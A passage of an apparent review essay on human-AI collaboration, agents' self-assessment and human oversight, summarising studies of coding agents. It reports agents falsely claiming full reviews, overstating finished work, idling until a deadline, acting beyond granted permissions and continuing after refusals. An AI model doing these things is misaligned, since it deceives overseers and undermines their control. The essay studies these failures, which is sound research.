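Suchman had described a similar effect in people who taught a learner to assemble a toy water pump. Instructors who could see the learner began with brief descriptions and added detail if he seemed lost. Those who had to record or write their instructions in advance over-explained, because they had to anticipate every difficulty. People may therefore write long briefs partly because the work will run for hours without a chance to talk. But Petridis and colleagues' participants wrote longer briefs for the AI even though both projects were supposed to last for months, so they must also have expected less of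 it.

Nobody carried out the briefs, so the study shows what experienced users believed but not whether they were right. They wrote for the models of the time, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, and some of their caution may be a habit they learned from weaker models. Participants also assumed more initial common ground with the colleague, because they thought someone the company had hired would know the field, while they expected to have to give an AI the background.

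The briefs also contradict the advice that Klein and colleagues drew from the Viennese Waltz. A list of required outputs protects only against the misunderstandings its author foresees. Gary, for example, would not have listed the handouts separately if he thought the word "presentation" covered them. A statement of purpose can also cover omissions nobody foresaw, if the partner can reason from it. The participants told both partners the purpose, but trusted only the human to use it.

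*The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues, 2026) suggests judging work between people and AI systems by who has to repair misunderstandings. It draws on interviews with 16 designers, developers and other practitioners who worked on systems that use language models. In the simplest arrangement, the user makes a request and corrects the result afterwards. In what the paper calls weak collaboration, the back-and-forth looks like a partnership, but the user still has to work out what went wrong and redirect the model. In grounded collaboration, the system helps to expose misunderstandings, for example by restating its assumptions or indicating where it is uncertain.

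The teams they interviewed tried to reach the third arrangement by splitting work into small stages, asking the model to summarise the state of the task, and making changes easy to undo. These measures are reasonable, but the interviews do not show how much time they save. When a model restates assumptions, it can list only those it has identified, which is also the weakness of Veronica's hypothetical report to Gary.

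### Whether fluent machines have closed the gap

Language models have overcome several of the obstacles that Klein's group saw in 2004. They can interpret a shortened remark and rephrase an instruction. They can also keep a complete record of a conversation, which should make them better than most colleagues at remembering what has been said. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether models could still use evidence from earlier in a conversation once it had grown long and once the system had compressed it. GPT-5 remained right at all three stages in 76 of 100 cases, while several smaller open models lost most of this ability. The results for software repairs suggest that some leading models can also keep up with a user who changes her mind, at least when the files show the state of the work.

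How often a model asks questions depends partly on its instructions and training. A small model more than doubled its score on RIFTS when another program told it when to ask. The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built also asked selectively. So the low rates of clarification in the logs reflect how companies had set up their models and don't prove what models can do. Most of the measurements also predate the models of late 2026.

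People understand each other less well than critics of machines sometimes assume. Gary, Dave and Veronica worked for the same company and spoke the same language but still almost sent a man to Vienna without his materials. Laban's and Tack's groups compared each model with itself under easier conditions, so they didn't measure how well people would do if their instructions arrived in pieces and kept changing. People would probably cope well with the snowball problem, but they might do much worse on a large program.

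These are good reasons to drop the older claim that machines cannot take part in grounding at all, but they do not show that the gap has largely closed. The breakdown concerns what someone left out, which even a complete record does not contain. Nor does a record show which instructions still apply. The models in Tack and colleagues' maths conversations had a record of everything the user said and still failed on problems they could otherwise solve. An agent that hardly reacts to the stakes will also fail to ask when a question would be most useful, even if it asks often enough on average.

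Fluency may even make the remaining failures harder to catch. People could once tell from a machine's clumsy replies that it might have misunderstood them, but a model that has misunderstood now replies as smoothly as one that has understood. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Claude Haiku was among the best models on patients' first questions, but its score had dropped 25 points by the third. A patient who judged it by its first answer would have trusted the later ones too much.

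The evidence therefore suggests that language models have made common ground much easier to build, and easier to repair once somebody notices a problem. They have done less to help people notice problems. This may hardly matter in a short exchange where the user sees the result at once. It matters more as agents work for longer between conversations, because a mistaken assumption can affect more work before anyone discovers it.

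### Testing for what nobody mentions

*SWE-Clar* (2026) partly tests whether people and machines can establish common ground. It gives coding agents 100 software projects with incomplete requirements and lets them question a client before they start. It scores how well they clarify the requirements separately from whether the finished software passes every test, so good programming does not mask poor communication. However, the client is a program that withholds requirements until the agent asks, which does not reproduce the mistake of a person who omits a requirement because they wrongly assume the agent already has it.

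A fuller test would use real clients and compare agents with human partners. Before the job, the researchers would teach each client something essential as if it were common knowledge, such as that the accounts department needs the old file format. The partner's files would leave it out. In other jobs nothing would be missing, so partners who ask needless questions would lose time. Some clients would change a requirement halfway through, and the harm from a mistake would range from a few wasted minutes to the loss of all the work.

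The researchers would record how many omissions each pair found before those omissions caused harm, who found them, and how much time the client spent on briefing, answering questions and making corrections. They could also copy the agent's state partway through a job and ask the copy what it believed the client wanted, which would reveal a misunderstanding without alerting the original agent. If human pairs caught 80% of the omissions and human-agent pairs caught 60%, a little over 80 jobs with each kind of pair would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

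Agents would close the gap for that kind of work if they handled omissions and changes as well as human partners do, without asking more needless questions or requiring more effort from the client. If they did as well only when the client wrote twice as much, the gap would remain as extra work for her. If human-agent and human-human pairs both missed most of the omissions, the breakdown would be a limit on delegation in general, and a machine could remove it only by becoming better than a human colleague at suspecting that information is missing.

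## Whether machines can judge and report their own progress

People often discover a misunderstanding only when one of them notices that the work is going badly and tells the other. The Basic Compact requires a partner to speak up before dropping out, but a partner cannot do this if it does not know it is in trouble. Such a partner lacks what Feltovich and colleagues call progress appraisal, the ability to judge how far the work has got, whether it is on course and whether it is likely to fail, and to tell those who depend on it.

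### What counts as progress

Progress depends on who is judging and what they want. Two baseball teams will agree on which inning it is but not on whether the game is going well. Even people with the same aim can disagree because they look at different parts of the work. Feltovich and colleagues quote an account of Kosovo shortly before a wave of ethnic violence. United Nations officials saw progress because more displaced Serbs were returning and more police officers came from minorities. But the elected assembly was marginalising its own minority members, which suggested that tensions were close to breaking point. A coding agent that has edited eight files out of ten may report that it is 80% finished, while the colleague waiting to test the program still has nothing she can use.

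How soon the others need to know about a delay depends on what sets the timing of the work. Feltovich and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

- Some deadlines are fixed in advance, such as the closing date for a research proposal, and everyone can plan around them.
- Some timing is contingent on other people's work. A co-author who cannot write her part until a colleague has analysed the data needs to know how the analysis is going.
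- Outside events can impose a limit, as when a pilot is waved off from a landing site and has to find another within reach of the remaining fuel.
- A result may be useful only for a while. A photograph of an active battlefield goes out of date much faster than a geological survey of the same place.

An early warning that a result will come too late to be useful gives the others more choices. They can add people to the job, get the result from somewhere else, or make do with part of it.

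The most direct evidence of progress is a landmark, something that should have appeared by now if all is well. A driver who expected to have crossed a bridge already will suspect a wrong turn. He can also compare the fuel he has used with what the journey normally takes, and revise his arrival time when he meets an obstacle, such as a closed exit, or realises he has made a mistake. A mistake he catches at once may barely delay him. All of this takes experience, because someone who does not know how long a stage usually lasts cannot tell when one is taking too long.

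Feltovich and colleagues describe machines as having "excruciatingly detailed access" to their internal functions but typically failing to infer what their current state implies for the future. For example, a robot may record its battery level and speed many times a second without calculating that it will run flat before it reaches the end of the pier. Machines may also fail to detect things around them that will affect the work. They therefore tend to fail without warning, or to report trouble too late for anyone to act.

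### Two people and seven robots at a port

In a field exercise, Feltovich's group tried out some rules for reporting progress. A remote commander and an on-site lieutenant worked with an unmanned aircraft, an unmanned boat and five other robots. They surveyed a port for underwater obstacles, explosives, unsound piers and armed resistance. When they detected an intruder, they had to seal off the area and search it.

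The group wrote the rules as policies of the kind that a separate system enforces. They specified who had to hear about what:

- A robot acknowledged every command it accepted.
- It told the person who had given the command when the action was over, whether it had completed the action, aborted it or failed. During a continuing task such as a search, it also reported changes, for instance that it had found its target or lost it again.
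- It told its team leader when somebody above the leader gave it an order, and when it started or finished something on its own initiative.
- It told its peers when a joint task was over or when the team had abandoned its goal.

The rule about orders from above covered cases where the commander took over a robot that the lieutenant was using. Without the rule, the lieutenant would see the robot leave for no apparent reason.

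Without exceptions, these rules would have produced too many messages. Someone steering a robot by remote control gives it many small commands and can see what it does, so the robot did not acknowledge each command or report success. It also skipped these messages when asked a question, since its answer showed that it had received the question. But the robot still had to report if one of these actions failed.

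The robots could report that they had finished or failed, but not yet that they were struggling or delayed. Feltovich and colleagues hoped to add this later. Reporting difficulty or delay is much harder because a program ends when the robot finishes or fails, but keeps running as normal while the robot spends ten minutes trying to get round a crate. The demonstration showed that a mixed team could follow such rules, but no second team did the same job without them, so nobody knows how much the messages helped.

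### Silent compensation

A machine can even make a situation look better than it is by compensating for a growing problem. If ice builds up unevenly on an aircraft's wings, one wing loses more lift than the other, and the autopilot keeps the aircraft level by moving the controls further and further. The flight seems normal until the autopilot reaches the limit of what it can correct. It then hands control to the pilots, who must make a large correction before they have had time to find out why it is needed.

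In *The 'problem' with automation* (1990), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman discussed a China Airlines Boeing 747 whose outer right engine lost power over the Pacific in February 1985. The autopilot corrected for the pull to the right until it could do no more, and the aircraft then rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. Norman thought that a human first officer in the autopilot's position would probably have mentioned that the aircraft kept pulling to one side. In his view, the problem was that the autopilot gave the crew too little feedback as it worked, not that it did too much.

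In its official 1986 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board put more of the blame on the captain. The crew knew that the engine had lost power and were trying to restore it, so the autopilot did not hide the engine failure. According to the board, the captain was preoccupied with the engine and failed to monitor the flight instruments properly, and his over-reliance on the autopilot contributed to the accident. He lost control after disconnecting it. He had missed how much correction the autopilot was applying, which he could have seen from the tilt of the control wheel. Norman still has a good argument, because someone who is busy with something else will notice a colleague's remark but not the tilt of a control wheel.

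Designers usually respond to this problem with an alarm that goes off at a fixed threshold, such as when the autopilot has used 80% of its available correction. If the correction rises steadily from zero, the crew get eight minutes' warning when ice would take the autopilot to its limit in 40 minutes, but only four seconds when a failing engine would take it there in 20 seconds. In rough air, brief corrections may set off the alarm repeatedly when nothing is wrong. Lowering the threshold gives more time in an emergency but causes more false alarms, so the crew learn to ignore it. A better alarm would estimate how long the autopilot has left and allow for the weather, but this would require the machine to work out what its state means for the flight, which is the ability it lacked to begin with.

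### Predicting whether the work will succeed

Language-model agents can be asked how a job is going, but their answers can be too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents built on three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed the finished code, which it could read but not run, and estimated the chance that the attempt had succeeded. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates averaged 73%, when the true success rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 61% against 27%.

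Lowering the estimates would not have been enough, because they also barely distinguished successful tasks from failed ones. Given one task it had completed successfully and one it had failed, GPT-5.2 Codex had a 58% chance of giving the successful one the higher estimate, compared with 55% for Claude, 51% for Gemini and 50% for guessing. All three did slightly better before the work began, at 53% to 64%, although they had less information then. A plausible-looking patch may have made them more confident afterwards, but the differences between the earlier and later results were too small to be statistically significant.

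Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates of the chance of success during the work, when a warning would be most useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% when a quarter of the work was done to 17% when three quarters was done. It fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed, so a person who stepped in whenever Claude lost confidence would have interrupted many tasks that were going to succeed.

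Asking the reviewing agent to hunt for bugs helped, reducing the share of failed tasks that received an estimate of at least 70% from 72% to 45%. For GPT, bug-hunting lowered the estimates for good and bad work about equally, and a simple mathematical correction worked better. The other two models seemed to become somewhat better at recognising bad work, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

Models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested them on tasks done by typing commands into a computer, and they overestimated their success by between 13 percentage points, for GLM-5.2, and 41, for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. All the models lowered their predictions on the harder set of tasks, but not by enough to match their actual success.

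Training can make a model's stated confidence more useful. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a small model that was rewarded when its stated confidence matched the outcome. Its confidence became a usable early warning of failure, and it completed as many tasks as before. However, it had learned which tasks it tended to fail, not how to recognize when a particular attempt was going wrong. The successful experiments used text-based simulations, so it is unclear how well the method would work on software projects.

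### Claims of finished work

People who delegate long jobs seldom watch each step, so they may have only the agent's final report to judge the work by. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reports are true in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models sets of files to review, for example to find security problems in a billing service, and asked them to report the scope of their review. Every set was small enough for the model to read in full, and nothing in the set-up prevented it from doing so. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen at least one line found only in that file.

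The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent's report either claimed a full review or gave no indication that any files had been skipped. The table shows the outcomes of 100 runs for four of the models.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Left the gap out | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
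| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. This suggests that the skipped files mattered, even though the agents may have had good reason to think they did not. The agents that made false claims also had a record of which files they had opened, so they could have reported truthfully without predicting anything.

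Coding agents also misreport their work in real projects. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from developers' conversations with coding agents against records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. The share of work that was bad could be different, because an agent can do a job properly and still misdescribe part of it.

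Yang and colleagues also studied cases in which a developer challenged an agent's claim and the agent backed down. In one, a program kept reporting that its database tables were missing. The agent added code and said the tables would now exist when the program needed them, but it had not checked that the code worked. The developer restarted the program and got the same errors. The agent then found that its code was discarding every instruction for creating a table, because each block of instructions began with a comment. Overstated success of this kind made up 69% of the disputed claims. Sorting out a problem took the developer 4.3 further messages on average, plus about 13 minutes of the agent's time, which excludes the time the developer spent thinking and typing.

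False progress reports mostly overstate what the agent has done. *AgentSWE* (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents. Records contradicted nine of their reports, all of which claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. If this small sample is representative, people can usually believe an agent that admits a problem and should reserve their checking for reports of success. Agents may have learned to overstate their progress in training if their graders rewarded work that looked finished.

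### How long a job will take

A partner also needs to know when to expect the result. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them on the same tasks. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes, but the median time taken was 13 minutes for Claude Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Individual forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol. Most were too high, whereas people usually underestimate how long their own work will take.

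The forecasts did rise roughly in proportion to the time that tasks took, so the agents could tell a long task from a short one. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), models did no better than chance, and sometimes worse, at choosing which of two tasks would take them longer. But those pairs were chosen so that the task that looked more complicated was not necessarily the slower one. The models seem to judge time by how difficult a task looks, which works only when tasks that look harder also take longer.

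Agents have no internal clock, so they have to infer the time from what they can read. When Sol's session contained timestamps and similar clues, its estimates of how long a finished job had taken were typically within 7% of the actual time. After Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed these clues, its estimates were typically off by a factor of more than five.

The agents were also asked to work for a set time. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, whatever time was requested. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs with readable records, Astra seemed to finish the job and then slept until the time was up. In another 74 it went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. So a colleague who saw that the agent was still running could not conclude that work remained.

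### Whether agents say when they are stuck

Feltovich's robots could not report that they were struggling. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested whether coding agents can. They took 102 programming tasks that an agent could solve and added obstacles, some of which only outside help could remove. In one example, the agent had to fix a bug in a folder that it had no permission to change. For each run, they identified the step at which the agent had seen enough to recognize the obstacle. In the example, the agent had reached that point once it had tried to edit the file, seen that another account owned it, and failed to change the permissions.

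When agents needed outside help, they had enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, on average after seven or eight steps. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. Some agents also tried to get around the obstacle in unauthorised ways. The eight models differed greatly. The two GPT-5.6 models never reached the step limit, while Kimi K2.5 reached it in most of its runs.

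This resembles the machine Feltovich and colleagues described in 2008, which has all the relevant details but does not act on what they imply. The experiment cannot show whether an agent failed to draw the conclusion or drew it and carried on. But when Chen and colleagues gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions for using it, the share that ran out of steps fell from 34% to 6.7%. This drop suggests that many of them could recognise the impasse but had lacked a clear sign that stopping was acceptable, even though they had always been able to end a run and mark the result as unverified.

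The model Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the new tool. Chen and colleagues added a monitor that detected combinations of errors suggesting a problem and prompted the model to consider its remaining options. With the monitor, the model asked for help in 42.5% of the runs that needed it, up from 16.3%. Once a simulated helper had removed the obstacle, the model's task completion rate rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

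Setting the alarm threshold was a problem here too. Some obstacles were temporary faults that cleared after one or two more tries, so an agent that called for help at the first error would give up on work it could have done. With the new tool, ten runs failed because the agent stopped too early. The monitor was less likely to make this mistake because it waited for several pieces of evidence pointing to the same cause.

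A good handover also requires the agent to report its progress, not just stop at the right time. Nearly all the agents' requests for help described the obstacle and what they needed, but 36% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, such as which changes it had already made and whether it had tested them. The person who takes over then has to find this out, which adds to the work of coordinating.

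Missing information is even harder for agents to notice, because it produces no error message. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), models with complete instructions solved 75% to 89% of tasks within three attempts. When the instructions contained gaps or contradictions and the models had to decide when to ask a person about them, they solved 4% to 24%. A model improved after being trained to ask better questions.

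### People misjudge progress as well

The best-known evidence that people may not be able to make up for a machine's poor judgement comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or disallowed AI tools for each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

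A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developers thought it had taken 80. Their mistake is understandable, because to judge the effect of AI they had to imagine how long the same job would have taken without it. But people have to make this judgement when they decide whether to keep working with a machine or take over the job themselves.

The slowdown appears to have ended. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for ten of the original developers, with a range from 38% less to 9% more, and by 4% for 47 new developers, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR put little trust in these figures and thought the true benefit was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without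 AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. Some could not say how long a task had taken because they had worked on something else while the agent was running.

A later pilot avoided this problem by asking everyone to make the same model-training program run faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This shows a large gain from a better model, but not how either group would have done without AI. None of the later results show whether developers have become better at judging their own progress, and METR still regards developers' reports of very large speed-ups as potentially unreliable.

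### How accurate a partner's reports need to be

The accuracy a report needs varies across joint work, because the report has to be accurate enough to lead the other party to do the right thing. Suppose that checking a job takes half an hour, an uncaught failure wastes five hours, and a check always catches a failure. A check is then worth making whenever the chance of failure is above 10%, so the agent's estimates have to be accurate around that point. An estimate of 60% when the true figure is 80% makes no difference, since the person should check in either case.

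An agent can also be perfectly calibrated, in the sense that its estimates match the success rate on average, without helping a person decide which jobs to check. If 20 jobs in 100 fail and the agent gives every job an 80% chance of success, the person would have to check all 100, which takes 50 hours. If the agent instead picks out 30 jobs to check, that takes 15 hours, but each failure it overlooks wastes five more. This takes less time than checking every job only if the 30 include at least 14 of the 20 failures. Picking 30 jobs at random would catch about six. If each overlooked failure wasted 50 hours, the agent would have to catch all 20.

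The agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were far from this standard. A developer who accepted every patch with an estimate of 70% or more would have let through 72% of the failures after ordinary reviews and 45% after bug-hunting reviews. Newer agents may do better, but the studies from autumn 2026 give little reason to think they are good enough to decide which of their own jobs a person can leave unchecked.

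A warning must also arrive while the other party can still use it. If a colleague would need a day to do the analysis herself, an accurate warning one hour before the deadline comes too late. Researchers should therefore measure an agent's accuracy at the last point when its partner could still change plans, rather than when the work is finished. A range would often be more useful than a single forecast. If an agent estimates that it needs between 10 and 40 minutes, and such estimates are right nine times out of ten, a colleague can plan her morning around them.

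Warnings also take up attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a developer with several agents that may all need her at once. It suggests that an agent keep looking for the answer while its question waits in the queue, and withdraw the question if it finds one. An agent that speaks up readily would then take less of her attention, though it could still crowd out a more urgent request from another agent.

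Outside tools can supply some of what a machine would otherwise have to judge about its own progress. Agents estimated elapsed time badly from memory but almost exactly with a clock, and Qwen asked for help much more often once a separate program was watching for trouble. Yang and colleagues built a checker that compares an agent's report with the record of its work. It scored 93% at telling faithful reports from unfaithful ones, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. A team could use such tools now, without waiting for agents that can better judge their own work.

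These instruments work because the record shows whether the agent did something, such as open a file. In other work, progress is a matter of opinion. Feltovich and colleagues contrasted a robot closing a known distance to its target with a task in which people have to combine several uncertain estimates and may not agree on the goal. They expected judging progress on the second kind of task to remain a "daunting problem". For example, the AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested as researchers presented weak results as findings despite dozens of critical reviews.

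## Whether oversight requires understanding

An agent that misjudges its own progress needs somebody else to notice when the work is going wrong. In oversight, a person monitors an automated agent and can correct or stop it. Oversight is a joint activity, because what the supervisor should do depends on what the agent has done and what it will do if she leaves it alone. If the limit claim is right, then as the agent does more between her checks, it will eventually do more than she can follow. Being able to stop it will then be of little use, because she won't know when to do so. The opposing view is that she can catch the mistakes that matter without following the agent's work.

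### Approving, checking and understanding

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, distinguishes approving an agent's work from understanding it, and points out that someone who understands nothing can satisfy a rule that requires only approval. A supervisor can also check a result against what she asked for, which takes more effort than approving it but often less than understanding it.

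Suppose a shop manager asks an agent to remove duplicate records from the customer database. The agent finds 4,000 and asks for permission to delete them. If she knows that the shop has only 5,000 customers, she can refuse. But approval helps only if the person can tell from the request itself that something is wrong. If 4,000 sounds plausible to her, she will say yes.

Someone who has an agent delete duplicate customer records can check the result by searching for duplicates that remain. This would expose an agent that had missed half of them, but not one that had treated any two records with the same name and address as one customer, and so had deleted the record of a father who lives with a son of the same name. Understanding the agent's rule could expose this mistake even if nobody had thought to test for it, because anyone who knows the rule can think of families it will get wrong.

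Explanation also takes the most time, and it doesn't undo anything. If the manager learns about the rule after the deletion, she still needs a backup. The agent's explanation may also be untrue. Lumbroso imagines an agent that says it resolved a conflict between two versions of some code by keeping the newer one. This might be true, or it might just head off further questions. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to something that no longer exists, the supervisor can check that claim. She can also infer from it when the agent would have chosen differently.

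Lumbroso proposes that agents record such a condition with every consequential choice. A second reader could then test the record by using it to predict what the agent would do if circumstances changed. By this standard, a supervisor understands an agent's work to the extent that she can predict what the agent will do. Klein and colleagues required the same ability of partners in any joint activity.

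A person overseeing a machine may not need to understand its work at every level. Lumbroso had AI agents build a mobile app although he did not know the programming language. He tested whether people could do each thing the app was for, and the agents sent him screenshots and reasons for their choices. When the text was too small, he told them that users had to be able to read the screen at a glance, a principle they could apply to later choices. He could verify that the app served its purpose, and he could read and question the agents' reasons for how they had written the code, but only someone else could verify those reasons. This is one person's account of his own project, and he acknowledges that a skilled user might have got good results in other ways.

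### How many agents one person can supervise

The time that supervision takes limits how many agents one person can look after. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, worked out this limit for robots. They measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect tolerance, meaning how its performance declines once the user stops paying attention to it. Its neglect time is how long it can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Its interaction time is how long the user then needs to deal with it. The number of robots one person can operate is

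neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

If an agent can run for 30 minutes between checks and each check takes 5 minutes, the agent takes up 5 minutes of its supervisor's time in every 35. She can therefore supervise at most 7 agents. If harder work lengthens each check to 15 minutes, each agent takes up 15 minutes in every 45, and she can supervise only 3.

For supervisors, the claim that limited understanding limits automation means that agents' working alone for longer helps a supervisor oversee more of them only if she can check more of their work per minute. If agents could run for 300 minutes and a check still took 5 minutes, she could supervise 61. But each agent would have done ten times as much between checks as one that runs for 30 minutes, and if checking its work also took ten times as long, she could supervise only 7, as before.

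The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The agents need attention at different times. If three finish together, two of them have to wait.
- Their tasks are independent. If one agent's changes affect another's work, she has to check them together.
- She does nothing but supervise.
- A check takes the same time however many agents she has.

Olsen and Goodrich doubted the last assumption. They thought that regaining context probably sets the upper limit on how many robots one person can manage, however capable the robots are, because the person has to choose which robot to attend to and then work out what it has been doing. If each additional agent adds one minute to every five-minute check, a supervisor can keep up with only 4 agents that run for 30 minutes between checks, instead of 7.

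A person supervising several robots also has to know when to return to each one. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long the person thinks it can. In their study, the two most common versions of the fan-out formula overestimated how many robots people could supervise. In their model, this overestimate grows as the person's judgment of the robot's ability gets less accurate. So a person who predicts robots badly can supervise fewer of them, even if the robots are just as capable.

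The formula also doesn't measure how good the checks are. A supervisor who approves each agent's work in ten seconds could look after 181 agents that each run for 30 minutes, even if the supervisor understood none of them.

### What developers do in practice

Developers mostly look for ways to avoid reading everything a coding agent produces. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of these agents in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. Before the agent started, the users wrote standing instructions, restricted what it could do and worked out a plan with it. They rarely watched it work, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Most of the oversight they described was reviewing the agent's work afterwards.

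They relied on four shortcuts for this review. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's output for anything odd, and trusted it on subjects they did not know. One had released a feature written in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, but admitted that he did not know the language well enough to judge the code.

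These shortcuts save time when the agent is right. However, an agent may depart from its plan, and people who trust it most where they know least are also least able to notice its mistakes there. Several developers also said they understood code less well when they had not written it. One who wanted to change something as small as a font size spent a long time working out how the agent's code worked.

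Another developer read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions based on his knowledge of how the code worked. His reason would hold even if the agent never made a mistake. The code was part of a larger system, and he could not do his share of the joint work without understanding his own part.

A different problem is that people who approve agents' actions one at a time do not always fully understand what the agents do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood what agents do only partially or not at all. In the survey, 73.0% claimed full understanding, 24.3% partial understanding and 0.9% none.

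The interviewees answered in conversation, while the survey respondents chose from a list, so the gap between the two groups does not prove that the survey respondents were overconfident. But 62.6% of the survey respondents also said they sometimes doubted agents' claims about what they were doing, so at least 41 of the 115 must have both claimed full understanding and had these doubts. They may have meant that they understood the finished work, since many interviewees knew what an agent had produced but not what steps it had taken.

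Of the 107 respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. An interviewee who sometimes turned the requests off complained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests. That rate alone does not show carelessness, because most requests may be harmless. Respondents also adjusted their attention sensibly, with 76.6% looking more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges.

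People who review an agent's requests carefully may still not know what they have agreed to. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking but continued the job. He could not tell whether it was still staying within the limits he had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach.

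Writing rules in advance does not necessarily help. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants' rules blocked less unwanted behaviour than either approving each action or having a model review it. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision, and people explicitly approved most of the unwanted actions that went through.

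### Whether supervision wears out the supervisor

A supervisor's understanding may also fade as she supervises. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more than people can review, so people stop reading closely. Because they no longer do the work themselves, they lose the skills to judge it. If companies then train models on people's approvals, the models may learn to write confident, simple summaries that tired people accept.

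The paper's warning extends Bainbridge's argument about industrial operators to people who supervise AI agents, and it fits the automation conundrum that Endsley described. The warning rests on reasoning rather than a new experiment. Most of the evidence for lost skills comes from other kinds of automation or from people using AI to write and solve problems. The paper reports no study that followed supervisors of agents for months to see whether they caught fewer mistakes.

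Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine gives people a page to judge, while an agent takes actions that its user is supposed to authorise. They accept that better tools would help, but think employers have to act too. They suggest rotating supervisors, having people regularly do the work without AI, and not letting people supervise an agent if they benefit when its work is approved.

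Showing supervisors more of what an agent does could make the overload worse. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) instead tried showing them the effects of the agent's actions. Their program draws a map of a software project. Each box stands for something the software does, such as tracking a budget, and arrows show how the parts work together. When the agent changes the code, the map highlights the affected parts.

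Of sixteen developers, eight chosen at random used the map alongside a chat window, and the other eight used the chat window alone. All had the same agent and completed three tasks, each building on the last. They then answered questions about the project, and a language model scored their answers without being told who had used the map. The table shows the median results.

| Measure | With map | Chat only |
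|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had built (out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Knowledge of how parts of the project relate (out of 18) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Knowledge of where the code is (out of 5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Minutes for the second task | 10.3 | 14.5 |
| Minutes for the third task | 9.6 | 11.9 |
| Trust in the agent (4 to 20) | 17 | 18 |

With so few people, most of these differences could be due to chance. The map may have helped developers see how the parts fitted together, but it did not clearly improve their understanding overall.

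Every developer in both groups passed every test on all three tasks, yet the typical developer earned little more than a third of the points on questions about what the agent had just built. All eight map users also admitted accepting some changes without properly checking them. So people can get correct results from an agent without understanding its work, at least when someone else has written good tests. Chou and colleagues planted no errors that the tests would miss, so the study cannot show whether the developers who understood more would have been better supervisors.

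### A false tip to the police

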